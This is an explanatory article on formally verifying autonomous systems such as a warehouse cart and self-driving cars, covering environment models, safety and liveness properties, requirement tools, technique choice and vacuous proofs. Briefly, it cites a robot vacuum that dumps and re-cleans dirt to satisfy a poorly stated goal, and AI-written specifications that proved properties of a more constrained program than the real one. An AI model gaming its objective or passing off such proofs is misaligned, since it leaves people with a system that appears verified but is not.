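# Formal verification of autonomous systems with a specified model and environment

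## What a proof about an autonomous system says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to device drivers and operating systems. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions as it runs, with little or no human oversight, such as a delivery robot, a driverless car or a software agent. A proof about such a system covers every situation allowed by a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, including situations nobody would have thought to test. The proof doesn't cover situations outside that description, and describing the surroundings is usually the hard part for a machine that moves among people and objects.

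One example is a driverless cart that carries goods through a warehouse and must not hit the pallets in the aisles. It is moving at 2 m/s and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Its designers assume that the brakes slow it at 1 m/s² or more. Every 0.1 s, its software reads the sensors and decides whether to accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and the cart follows that decision until the next one.

### The three inputs

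*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the typical verification problem as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a requirement Φ in a formal language. The question is whether S, running in E, always satisfies Φ. For the cart, S consists of the software's decision rule and the equations of motion. E describes the floor, where the pallets may stand, and whether they may move. Φ is the requirement that the cart's distance from every pallet stays above zero.

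E can represent many environments rather than one particular warehouse. In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) use a model that selects any obstacle at any position each time the robot makes a decision. If the robot is safe for every possible selection, it is also safe from the nearest obstacle, so one proof covers every arrangement of obstacles. They also use symbols instead of numbers for the robot's acceleration, braking and reaction time, so the result holds for a whole family of robots.

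A verification tool reports whether a model meets its requirement. Suppose the programmer reasons that a cart at 2 m/s with brakes of 1 m/s² needs 2 m to stop, and so writes a rule that lets it accelerate whenever the nearest pallet is more than 2 m ahead. The tool reports that the model fails and returns a counterexample, a run of the model that breaks the requirement. In this run, the pallet is 2.05 m away, so the cart accelerates. By the next decision it has covered 0.205 m and reached 2.1 m/s. It now needs 2.205 m to stop but has only 1.845 m, so it hits the pallet at roughly 0.85 m/s. The correct threshold adds the distance covered before the next decision to the braking distance from the higher speed, which gives 0.205 + 2.205 = 2.41 m. The general condition that Mitsch and colleagues prove sufficient gives the same figure.

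A counterexample is a run of the model that the real cart may be unable to perform. If E allows pallets to slide by themselves, the tool will find collisions that could never occur. Modellers often accept this, because an environment model that allows too much behaviour is safer than one that allows too little. But Seshia and colleagues expect that, for a car in rush-hour traffic, such permissive models would produce so many false alarms that verification would be useless.

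Declaring a false property proved is a worse error than failing to prove a true one. A method is sound if it never makes the worse error. A tool that checks the cart's position only at the moments of decision is not sound. At 2 m/s the cart covers 20 cm between decisions, so a model that treats the cart as a point could place it 10 cm short of a post 5 cm thick at one check and 5 cm beyond the post at the next. The tool would report no collision. A sound method has to account for the motion between checks, and may therefore fail to prove some true properties.

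### How a proof differs from a test

A test runs the cart, or a simulation of it, from one starting point among one arrangement of pallets. Infinitely many such runs are possible, so a thousand tests can expose a fault but can't show that there are none.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles driverless cars must travel without a failure to demonstrate a given level of reliability. If R is the probability of completing a mile without a failure, then demonstrating R with confidence C takes n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R) failure-free miles. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet's death rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death. At the time of the report, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

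Driving that distance is now feasible. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence from real streets, which no proof can offer. But the crash rate is an average, with a confidence interval, over the mix of roads and situations the fleet has met so far. That average could be very good even if a rare combination of circumstances led to a crash every time.

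A proof would reveal that combination if the model contains it, but a proof cannot establish whether the model does, as Mitsch and colleagues point out. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) likewise distinguishes formal reasoning, which establishes properties within a model, from empirical evaluation, which examines how well the model's predictions match the environment. For the cart, a proof can establish that 2.41 m is enough if the brakes deliver 1 m/s², but someone still has to measure the brakes by testing the cart on the floor.

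### Safety and liveness

"The cart never touches a pallet" and "the cart eventually reaches the loading bay" are different kinds of requirements and need different proofs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the difference formally. It treats a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if all its runs are in the set.

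Informally, a safety property means that some bad thing never happens. The exact condition is that whenever a run breaks the property, some finite beginning of the run is already beyond repair, whatever follows. Touching a pallet is like this: from the instant of contact, nothing the cart does later can make the statement true again. A liveness property means that some good thing eventually happens, and here the condition is that every finite beginning can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. A cart that has stood behind a pallet for an hour may yet reach the bay, so no finite observation refutes the claim that it will. (Adding a deadline changes the kind. "Reaches the bay within ten minutes" is a safety property, because a stopwatch can show the violation.)

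A cart that never leaves its charging station satisfies the safety requirement that it touch nothing, so designers usually want a liveness requirement too, such as that the cart reach the bay. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is obvious for "the cart reaches the bay and touches nothing on the way", but the theorem also covers properties where it is much harder to see.

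To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. For the cart, it is roughly that the gap ahead exceeds the stopping distance. To prove liveness, one looks for a quantity that keeps decreasing and cannot decrease forever, such as the number of aisle sections left before the bay. Mitsch and colleagues prove both kinds of result for ground robots, but they use "liveness" in a weaker sense. Their proofs show that at least one run of the model reaches the goal, while Alpern and Schneider's definition would require every run to reach it.

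### The condition in the theorem

A positive result from a verification tool is relative to E, so it is an if-then statement. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) give its form in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*: "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." Their ψ is the requirement, which Seshia and colleagues call capital Φ. Their small φ stands for the assumptions about the environment, and E is the model that allows whatever φ allows. For the cart, the theorem would be that if the pallets stay where they are, the floor lets the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s², and the cart starts with room to stop, then it never touches a pallet.

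A system with a flawless proof of this kind can still go wrong in two ways.

One possibility is that φ is false. If someone spills oil in an aisle, the brakes might slow the cart at only 0.5 m/s². The cart begins to accelerate with a pallet 2.41 m ahead, which the verified rule only just allows, then brakes at the next decision and hits the pallet at about 1.5 m/s. The proof is still correct, because the theorem assumes stronger braking. A false φ does not always lead to a collision. With 10 m of clear aisle, the cart would stop in time on the same oil, but the proof would not guarantee it.

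The requirement ψ can also be wrong, so that the system satisfies it and people dislike the result. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark borrow an example from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will dump the same dirt and clean it up again indefinitely. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

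When obstacles can move, a cart can't be guaranteed never to touch anything, because a person can walk into it while it is stationary. A common replacement is what Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, which requires that the cart never be in contact with anything while it is moving. A cart can satisfy this and still stop in front of a forklift that has no room left to brake. Their stronger version requires the cart to leave others enough room to stop. Strengthening ψ often means adding assumptions to φ, which in this case must also cover how hard the forklift can brake and how quickly its driver reacts.

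The two failures can also combine. After φ stops holding, the system can continue to satisfy ψ through behaviour that would have been fine under φ but is now undesirable. For example, if dust settles on the cart's sensor, the software may detect obstacles everywhere and keep the cart still in front of a fire exit. The cart still satisfies ψ because it touches nothing.

No proof can show that ψ is the right specification, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to compare it with. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call this the problem of validity ("Did I build the right system?"), as opposed to verification ("Did I build the system right?"), and note that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code.

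### From the model to the deployed machine

The if-then theorem is still a statement about models. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, who collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, give a formula for the remaining step to the real machine:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". The letters stand for the following.

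| Symbol | Meaning | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model used in the proof | the decision rule, the equations of motion, the description of the pallets |
| x | material from the design stage, such as training data or calibration logs | the brake tests behind the figure of 1 m/s² |
| Ĝ | the abstract guarantee, a property of m and x | in the model, the gap to every pallet stays above zero |
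| w | the real system | the cart itself |
| e | the conditions it meets in operation | today's floor, pallets and lighting |
| u | all four together: w, e, m and x | the cart at work, paired with its model |
| A | the assumptions, a statement about u | the brakes reach 1 m/s² on this floor, a decision comes at least every 0.1 s, the pallets do not move |
| G | the operational guarantee, a property of w and e | the real cart touches no pallet |

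If the model has the abstract guarantee and the assumptions hold for this pairing of model and reality, then the real system has the operational guarantee.

A verification tool can establish the first bracket but not the second, because u includes a physical cart on a physical floor, which somebody has to inspect, measure or monitor. Since A ranges over both the model and the world, it can also include conditions on how the two must match. Li and colleagues give the example of a system whose analysis rests on recorded data, which assumes that sensor data in operation follows the same statistical distribution as the recordings.

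They also require every assumption to be falsifiable and satisfiable. "The environment behaves reasonably" is not falsifiable, because no measurement could show it to be false. An assumption that no warehouse could meet is not satisfiable, and it would make the formula useless by making it true whatever the system does.

The implication itself can be false for a real machine. Suppose the engineers timed the brakes on an empty cart and wrote A about the empty cart. Then A can hold and the model can satisfy the guarantee, but a fully loaded cart can still run into a pallet. A leaves out an assumption that the conclusion needs, and the notation doesn't show the omission. Claiming the implication for a particular machine means claiming that A lists every assumption needed.

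### What lies beneath the software

For ordinary software, the list of assumptions can be nearly complete. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark observe that a program's correctness is relative to a fixed and known machine model. The program runs on a processor and memory that engineers designed to behave in documented ways. For example, seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), has a machine-checked proof that extends down to its C code and, on some processors, to its binary code. The assumptions fit on one page, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof assumes, among other things, that about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors are correct, that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state, that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Most of these assumptions are specific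 enough for an expert to review by hand, and the developers think further proofs could in principle remove them. But they say some bottom layer of assumptions about the physical world always remains. The theorem does not cover a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory, for example.

The cart's software also runs on a processor, so a similar list applies to it. The cart also depends on the floor, the load, the pallets and the people, and no manufacturer has documented how those behave. Seshia and colleagues locate the difference at the boundary between S and E. In verification's classic successes, that boundary is well defined, and the verifier can let the environment do anything the interface permits. For a car in city traffic, it may be impossible even to name all the variables that matter.

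The difficulty remains after ten more years of work. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a specialist workshop, describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main external challenges. One of its case studies concerns a robotic arm for catching space debris. Researchers had formalised and checked 20 requirements for the arm, but trials on a physical testbed revealed gaps between requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation and what the hardware could do.

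Russell, Dewey and Tegmark mention that one can avoid part of the problem by proving only that the system acts correctly given the knowledge it has. For the cart, the theorem would be that whenever the sensors report a pallet within 2.41 m, the software does not choose to accelerate. This requires no model of the warehouse and is much easier to prove, but it does not rule out a pallet that the sensors miss.

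## Deciding what can be verified and choosing the technique

The first step in verifying a system is to split it into parts, because parts such as a camera, a braking rule and an electric motor need very different models. For some parts, nobody can yet write a suitable model. A theorem about the cart's decision rule alone needs no model of the warehouse.

### Splitting the system

Most autonomous machines contain some or all of these kinds of part:

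- *Decision logic* chooses the next action from a list, such as accelerate, hold speed or brake.
- *Motion control* turns that choice into motor and brake commands, and the machine then moves as physics dictates.
- *Perception* turns sensor readings into statements such as "pallet 3 m ahead".
- *Learned components* are neural networks and other programs whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules.
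- *Plain code* is everything else, including device drivers and the software that passes messages between parts.

These kinds overlap, since a car's perception usually relies on learned components. Robot builders have often done some of the splitting already. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) describes a common design with three layers: software that controls the hardware, middleware that connects the components, and decision-making software on top.

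For each part, the verifier asks whether somebody can write a system model, an environment model and a requirement. A part's environment includes the other parts. The cart's decision logic gets its information about the warehouse only from perception, so a proof about the decision logic relies on an assumption about how accurate that information is. That assumption becomes a requirement on perception. For example, if the laser scanner can overstate a distance by up to 5 cm, the decision logic has to use a threshold of 2.46 m instead of 2.41 m.

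Assumptions about a robot's surroundings are easy to lose track of. Luckcuck, Farrell and their co-authors found that some researchers verified a robot's decisions without modelling its surroundings, while others assumed the surroundings were static and known in advance. Another common approach is to assume that some component supplies the decision logic with true-or-false statements, such as "path clear". This keeps the sensor details out of the proof, but researchers often still assume that the surroundings are static and known.

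Missing information does not always rule out verification. If a supplier won't disclose how a component works, engineers can still write a condition on its outputs and check it during operation. If nobody can describe the environment, engineers may still be able to prove something about the decision rule alone. But if a component has no requirement, there is nothing to prove about it, so engineers have to rely on testing or redesign the system so that safety doesn't depend on that component.

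Splitting also keeps models small. If a model records the gap to the nearest pallet in centimetres, up to 10 m, and the cart's speed in centimetres per second, up to 2 m/s, it has about 200,000 combinations of values. Adding the same two quantities for one forklift raises that to about 40 billion. A model of the decision logic alone may only need to record whether a pallet is within 2.41 m.

Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, suggests identifying the components that matter most for safety and applying formal methods to those, where they allow it.

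### The techniques and what they need

The kind of model that somebody can write for a part largely determines the technique. (A hybrid system, in the table below, is one that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion, as the cart does.)

| Technique | Model it needs | What the user must state about the environment | Answer | What usually stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite set of states and the steps between them, or the program itself | Which events can happen, and when | Yes for every run of the model, or a counterexample | Too many states to search |
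| Probabilistic model checking | States and steps, with probabilities on the steps | How likely the events are | The probability that the requirement holds | Unknown probabilities, or too many states |
| Theorem proving for hybrid systems | Decision rules and equations of motion, with symbols allowed in place of numbers | Limits, such as an obstacle's top speed | A proof for all values that meet the stated conditions, or an unfinished proof | The time and skill it takes, especially to find invariants |
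| Reachability analysis | The controller and the equations of motion, usually with numerical ranges | Ranges for the starting states and for outside disturbances | A set containing every reachable state, usually up to a time limit | A set so large that it includes unsafe states the system cannot really reach |
| Neural network verification | The trained network with all its weights | The range of inputs to cover | Yes for every input in the range, an input that breaks the requirement, or no answer | The size of the network, or the lack of a formal requirement for images |
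| Code proof | The source code, with a statement of what each function expects and ensures | What the inputs, the hardware and other software may do | A proof for all allowed inputs, or a list of unproved conditions | The labour of writing the statements |
| Runtime verification | A condition to watch, but no model of the whole system | Nothing in advance, though the sensors must show whether the condition holds | A verdict on the current run | Events the sensors miss, or a warning that comes too late |

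The techniques differ in how much they help when verification fails. A model checker returns a run that shows what went wrong. A theorem prover may leave only an unfinished proof, and the user must work out whether the requirement is false or the proof needs another idea. Reachability analysis can also be inconclusive, because an overlap between the computed set and the unsafe states may come from the approximation.

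Probabilistic results need particular caution. A claim that the cart completes 99.9% of its deliveries on time depends on an estimate of how often people step into the aisle. The 2019 survey also points out that a probabilistic model checker can explore a behaviour only if the environment model gives it a probability, so the result does not cover unforeseen behaviour.

Runtime verification gives no guarantee before the system starts, but Luckcuck recommends it where nobody can model the intended environment accurately enough. Engineers can also have a tool generate a controller from the requirement instead of checking one that a programmer wrote. This approach is called synthesis, and *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) has several chapters on it. Engineers must still specify the requirement and describe the environment, which is the hard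 part.

### What researchers have used

*Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi et al., 2025) narrows 20,764 search results to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 about robots that can move around with some autonomy. Of these, 130 used model checking, 24 runtime verification and 18 theorem proving, while 31 combined different approaches (the categories overlap). By a separate count, 31 papers applied formal methods to at least one learned component. Such papers have become more common since 2018, but there were only about six in 2024.

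The survey updates the 2019 one, which covered 63 papers and recorded 32 uses of model checking, three of theorem proving, three of runtime monitoring and eight of combined methods. Model checking's share appears to have risen from 51% to 72%, but Azaiez and colleagues warn that the two surveys are hard to compare because their search methods differed. The older survey also put ten papers in a separate category for software frameworks, most of which included their own model checker.

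Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that model checking is popular because it runs automatically and because people without training in formal methods can understand the idea of checking every state. That makes it a reasonable first technique to try on decision logic. The surveys cover less work on motion. Of the 181 papers, 117 described the system through states and transitions, and only 12 used differential equations.

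These counts are weak evidence of which technique works best. Azaiez and colleagues named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving in their search terms, so, as they acknowledge, they can't compare these with approaches they didn't name. Their results have no separate category for reachability analysis. The 2019 survey left out work based on differential equations unless it was part of a hybrid approach. So the scarcity of work on motion partly reflects how the researchers searched.

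The counts also measure attempts rather than successes. A paper counts equally whether its model matched a working robot or only a diagram of one. Luckcuck and colleagues found few papers that produced runnable code from a formal specification, and in those it was often unclear how the code related to the model. Teams that tried a technique and gave up are less likely to publish, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the papers.

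Papers also don't show how much industry uses these methods. In an abstract for CAV's *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)* (2026), a workshop on verifying large systems from their parts, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace writes that big technology companies successfully use formal methods at scale, while defence and aerospace companies still face barriers. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) attributes industry's historically limited use of formal methods largely to the mathematical expertise they require. A technique may therefore be rare in a company because few engineers there can use it, even if it would suit the system well.

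### Published guidance

In 2019, Luckcuck and colleagues noted that developers had no standard guidelines for choosing a formal method. The 2026 workshop report by Farrell and colleagues proposes a selection method based on ten characteristics of a system:

- the openness of its environment, and the uncertainty about that environment
- how much the environment, the requirements and the implementation will change
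- the risk, meaning the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability
- the complexity of the software, the hardware and the perception (three separate ratings)
- how strictly the sector is regulated
- how much control humans have, and how quickly a human would have to take over.

A subgroup of the workshop's participants rated its case studies from 0 to 5 on each characteristic and drew the ratings as radar plots, with one axis per characteristic. All the systems scored 2 or 3 for change and 4 or 5 for risk, so those ratings barely distinguish them. Take-over time varied much more, with some systems at 5 and others at 1 or 2.

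Farrell and colleagues propose rating the techniques too, by how well they handle each characteristic, and then looking for one whose plot suits the system. They don't supply plots for the techniques, so engineers would have to make their own. They do suggest runtime verification as a wrapper around a high-risk system, to suppress dangerous manoeuvres. For complex perception, they suggest bounded model checking, which searches runs up to a fixed length. This second suggestion is surprising, because they say in the same report that traditional verification techniques usually capture uncertainty in perception poorly.

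The subgroup calls its ratings subjective, and another group might well score the same robot differently. The plots can also mislead because the area they enclose depends on the order of the ratings. Five ratings of 5 and five of 0 enclose no area if they alternate around the plot, but 40% of the maximum if the fives are adjacent. Comparing the ratings one at a time is safer.

The characteristics seem more useful as prompts for the three questions about each part. High openness, uncertainty or change suggests the environment model will be hard to write and may not stay accurate. Complex perception suggests trouble with the requirement, and complex software suggests too many states to check. If a human must take over within a second, that human can't be the fallback for a runtime monitor.

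Luckcuck offers five "recipes", each pairing an aspect of the system with a way to verify it. The recipes depend heavily on how engineers have arranged the system, so they are most useful while the design can still change.

Luckcuck recommends building a system's high-level decision logic from explicit rules that a tool can inspect, so that engineers can verify its decisions before operation. This verification assumes that the sensors are correct. Verifying tasks and missions is less demanding. Engineers write down what must be true before each task and what will be true after it, then check that each task's required conditions will hold when it starts. If the cart's "unload" task requires a pallet on board and nothing earlier in the mission guarantees one, engineers can find the fault without modelling the cart's motion.

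During operation, a governor can check a learned component's output and stop bad output from reaching the rest of the system. Luckcuck describes a car whose classifier alternates between "pedestrian" and "bicycle" when someone pushes a bicycle across the road. If the classification doesn't settle in time, the governor makes the car slow down and prepare to stop. A monitor can also enforce claims in a system's safety documents, such as a speed limit. Enforcement works even when nobody can inspect the decision logic, but the monitor must be able to intercept commands before they reach the motors.

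The remaining recipe is a logical barrier, a software restriction on where the machine may go or what it may decide. Engineers can build the barrier into the decision logic or enforce it with a monitor. For instance, if the cart approaches the edge of a loading dock at 2 m/s, the barrier must forbid acceleration within 2.41 m of the edge.

Checking decisions in advance shows what the software will choose, but a cart that never chooses to cross the edge might still slide over it. A monitor can stop the slide only if there is time to react and a safe action is available. Luckcuck therefore recommends using both advance checks and monitoring. The recipes come from published examples, but they are not yet a tested procedure, and Luckcuck lists implementing and refining them as future work.

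### The cart and a self-driving car

The table applies the questions to the warehouse cart and to a self-driving car in city traffic.

| Part | Cart | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logic | A few rules, stationary pallets and a clear requirement. Use model checking. | Some traffic rules have a formal version, but the environment model must say what other road users may do. Use model checking for selected rules. |
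| Motion control | Simple equations and a minimum braking strength. Use theorem proving. | Similar but longer equations, with ranges for tyre grip and for other vehicles' movements. Use reachability analysis or theorem proving for particular manoeuvres. |
| Perception | The requirement is a limit on the scanner's distance error. Measure the error, then monitor it. | Nobody has a formal definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Test, and put a governor on the output. |
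| Learned components | Perhaps a network that picks the route but can't override the braking rule. Collision safety needs no proof about it. | Perception and often the driving decisions. Use neural network verification for limited properties, and monitor the rest. |
| Plain code | Use code proof for the braking rule. | Use code proof for small components that are critical to safety. |

The answers for plain code are similar, although the car has far more of it. The main difference is the variety of traffic situations rather than the equations of motion. A car in a city meets many kinds of situation, some of which its designers won't have listed. Luckcuck and colleagues list a reachability analysis of two automated cars threatened by a wrong-way driver on a three-lane road, and a formalisation of some of the German rules on overtaking. Each covers a specified kind of situation.

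The cart's obstacle model is simple: pallets may stand anywhere, and they don't move. An equally simple model for the car, in which other vehicles may do anything, would be too permissive to be useful. The car's designers therefore have to assume limits on how other drivers behave, and real drivers may break them.

The cart and the car also differ in what they can do when a monitor raises an alarm. The cart can brake and wait in the aisle, which is safe as long as the pallets stay still and it has enough room to stop. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, so it needs another response, such as pulling over. Proving that this response is safe requires a separate environment model.

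A car is harder to verify if a single neural network turns camera images directly into steering and braking, because the decision logic is not separate from perception and a model checker has no explicit rules to inspect. Engineers must then rely mainly on testing, limited checks on the network and monitors around it.

According to Farrell and colleagues, the clearest successes so far tend to be in constrained places such as closed factories and warehouses. A car's developers can make its environment more like these by narrowing its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. A shuttle that drives at 20 km/h on a fenced road, with no pedestrians or other vehicles, needs an environment model not much longer than the cart's.

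## Writing the requirements and the environment model

A verification tool can't check "do not hit people" until somebody restates it in quantities in the model. For the cart, these could be its speed and the gap between it and the nearest person. Passive safety then means the gap stays above zero whenever the speed is above zero. Somebody must still decide how to treat a worker pushing a broken-down cart by its handle, because the cart is then moving and the gap is zero.

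### From a demand to a formula

Requirements like this one concern whole runs, so engineers usually write them in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time. The most common version is linear temporal logic (LTL). Its main operators are:

- G p, "always p": p is true now and in every later state.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or in some later state.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or in some later state, and p is true in every state before that.

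Three demands on the cart then look like this:

| Demand | Formula |
|---|---|
| Do not hit people | G (speed > 0 → gap > 0) |
| Deliver every order | G (order → F at_bay) |
| Do not leave the charger until the battery is full | docked U full |

The delivery formula has no deadline, so a cart that takes a year satisfies it. It also doesn't mention goods, so ten orders followed by one visit to the bay with nothing on board would satisfy it too. The charging formula covers only the first charge, and it requires that the battery eventually fills up. If the charger is broken, a cart that keeps waiting for a full charge violates the formula. A weaker "until" operator omits that requirement, and an engineer has to know which one the customer meant.

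Few engineers write such formulas comfortably, so several tools accept restricted English instead. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*, by Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, describes one such tool, which is open source and comes from NASA. The user writes a sentence from fields in a fixed order: the mode of operation, a condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. For the cart, one such sentence is "Whenever pallet_near Cart shall immediately satisfy !accelerating", where the exclamation mark means "not". FRET returns a temporal-logic formula, a diagram and an explanation in English. In its simulator, the user can change the signals and see whether the formula still holds.

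Small changes in wording can change what a requirement means. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell et al., 2025) added "whenever" and a field for probabilities to FRET, which raised the number of sentence patterns from 160 to 560. The older word "upon" triggers the response only at the moment the condition becomes true. With "upon" in the sentence above, the cart must not accelerate at the decision where a pallet first comes near, but it may accelerate 0.1 s later. If the user leaves out the timing, FRET assumes "eventually", which is rarely suitable for a braking requirement.

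Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used the tool on a robot that helps people to dress. They started from 146 requirements in plain English and ended with 117 distinct formal ones, because some sentences contained several demands and others meant the same thing. They also had to replace vague words with numbers, which an expert supplied from experience with dressing experiments in the laboratory. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one place and five time steps in another, and "a high level of accuracy" in detecting possible collisions became a probability of at least 0.9. The accuracy requirement is much easier to question as a number, because readers can see that a robot meets it even if it misses one possible collision in ten. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with the expert.

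One of the resulting sentences is "Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped". The formula FRET generated from it constrains the robot only at the moment it loses track of the user. A robot that stops for one time step and then moves again, still without knowing where the user is, satisfies the formula, so another requirement is needed to rule this out. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that "immediately" refers to the same time step in the model, so it doesn't guarantee that a physical arm stops without delay.

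They also checked whether the requirements were realisable, meaning that some implementation could meet all of them whatever the environment did. One requirement was that the robot immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. Two others were that, if speech was incomplete or the room was noisy, it use more than one channel of communication before confirming. The tool reported a conflict. It also found that the robot's initial state was underspecified, and it timed out on some groups of requirements.

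FRET cannot express "for every person in the building". To get round this, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues had to add auxiliary variables to seven of the requirements for an inspection rover (*Adventures in FRET and Specification*, 2025). The cart's formula avoids the problem by defining the gap as the distance to the nearest person.

### Ways to describe the environment

The most permissive environment model lets every input take any value at any moment. It needs no measurements, but if an obstacle can appear anywhere at any time, the cart can satisfy the requirement only by never moving. Even this model can be too narrow, because it varies only the inputs it lists. If it lists obstacles but not the slope of the floor, the proof doesn't cover ramps.

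Bounds on the values in the environment model are often enough to make the problem solvable. Suppose forklifts share the aisles and none exceeds 3 m/s. The cart needs up to 2.2 s to stop from 2 m/s, counting the 0.1 s before its next decision. A forklift coming towards it covers 6.6 m in that time. Adding this to the 2.41 m required for a pallet, the cart may accelerate only if the nearest forklift is more than 9.01 m away. The 3 m/s bound could come from the forklifts' speed limiters, but it no longer holds if a contractor brings in a forklift without one. Bounds taken from measurements are usually too low, because the highest recorded value is usually below the highest possible one. Separate bounds on several quantities can also allow combinations that never occur, such as a forklift carrying the heaviest load at top speed.

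An automaton adds the order of events, using states and the permitted steps between them. For a loading-bay door, the states might be closed, opening, open and closing, with no step from closed directly to open. A timed automaton also has clocks, so it can record that opening takes between 4 and 6 seconds. The states, steps and timings come from manuals, communication protocols or logs. The usual mistake is to omit a sequence, such as a power cut that leaves the door half open. In *Automatic Model Generation and Scalable Verification for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu (2020) used timed automata to plan the missions of driverless wheel loaders, and hybrid automata, which add continuous motion, to check that they avoid collisions. According to Gu, the two main challenges are building the models of the machines and their environment, and handling the size of the verification problem.

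For continuous quantities, engineers write equations with a bounded disturbance. If brake tests on the warehouse floor average 1.2 m/s² and vary by up to 0.2, the model for braking is

dv/dt = −1.2 + w, with |w| ≤ 0.2.

The disturbance w may change at every instant, so the model covers every pattern of grip that keeps the braking between 1.0 and 1.4 m/s². Oil on the floor would put the braking outside that range. The equation itself can also be wrong. If the brakes weaken as they heat up on a long ramp, braking depends on temperature, which the equation leaves out.

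Probabilities require the most information, because every modelled event needs a number. Frequencies in past records are the best source, but modellers often have none for rare faults. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016), a drone simulation meant to inform formal verification, bases the occurrence of faults on a uniform distribution and uses similar distributions for the positions of the objects that the drone must collect. Even good records leave some uncertainty. If nobody stepped into the aisle during 1,000 recorded trips, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% per trip, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that the trips are independent and that the future resembles the past, which may not hold if shift patterns change. Seshia and colleagues recommend giving each learned probability a range instead of a single value, so that the uncertainty carries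 through to the result.

Engineers can combine these descriptions in one model, using bounds for the forklifts, an automaton for the door and an equation for the brakes. Environments that contain people, or that the machine senses through a camera, raise further problems.

### Too permissive or too restrictive

A proof that every run meets the requirement in one environment model also holds in any model that allows only some of the same runs. A counterexample may not carry over, because the more restrictive model may exclude it. This suggests starting with a permissive model and adding a constraint only when a counterexample turns out to be impossible. For example, with no limit on speed, the tool will return a run in which a forklift crosses the warehouse in a tenth of a second. The 3 m/s limit excludes that run and is justified by the speed limiters.

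The same procedure can go wrong if the team adds whatever constraint makes the tool report success. If the model limits forklifts to 1 m/s, the cart may accelerate when a forklift is just over 4.61 m away, so it makes more deliveries. But the proof no longer applies to a warehouse where forklifts drive at 2 m/s. Specifications written by AI can also fail in this way. Three of the five incorrect verifications that *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) lists were valid proofs about a more constrained program than the real one.

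A team is more likely to notice that an environment model allows impossible situations than that it excludes real ones. The tool reports every false alarm that the impossible situations cause, and somebody has to spend an afternoon investigating it, but no tool lists the real situations that the model excludes.

### Vacuous proofs

In the extreme case, the assumptions exclude every run. Suppose one engineer assumes that no pallet is ever within 3 m of the cart, and another assumes that the cart starts 0.5 m from the pallet it has to collect. No run satisfies both assumptions, so every statement about all such runs is true, and the tool can prove both that the cart never touches a pallet and that it always touches one.

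Contradictory assumptions imply any statement P. Suppose the assumptions imply both A, "a pallet is within 3 m at the start", and "not A". From A it follows that "A or P" is true, and "not A" then leaves P. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning that it is formally valid but has no bearing on any real cart.

In a milder and more common form of vacuity, the condition that triggers the requirement never occurs. The requirement G (order → F at_bay) holds in any model where no order ever arrives, even if the cart cannot move. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) treats this "antecedent failure" as one of the main sources of vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes IBM engineers who reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design,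 and that these passes always pointed to a real problem.

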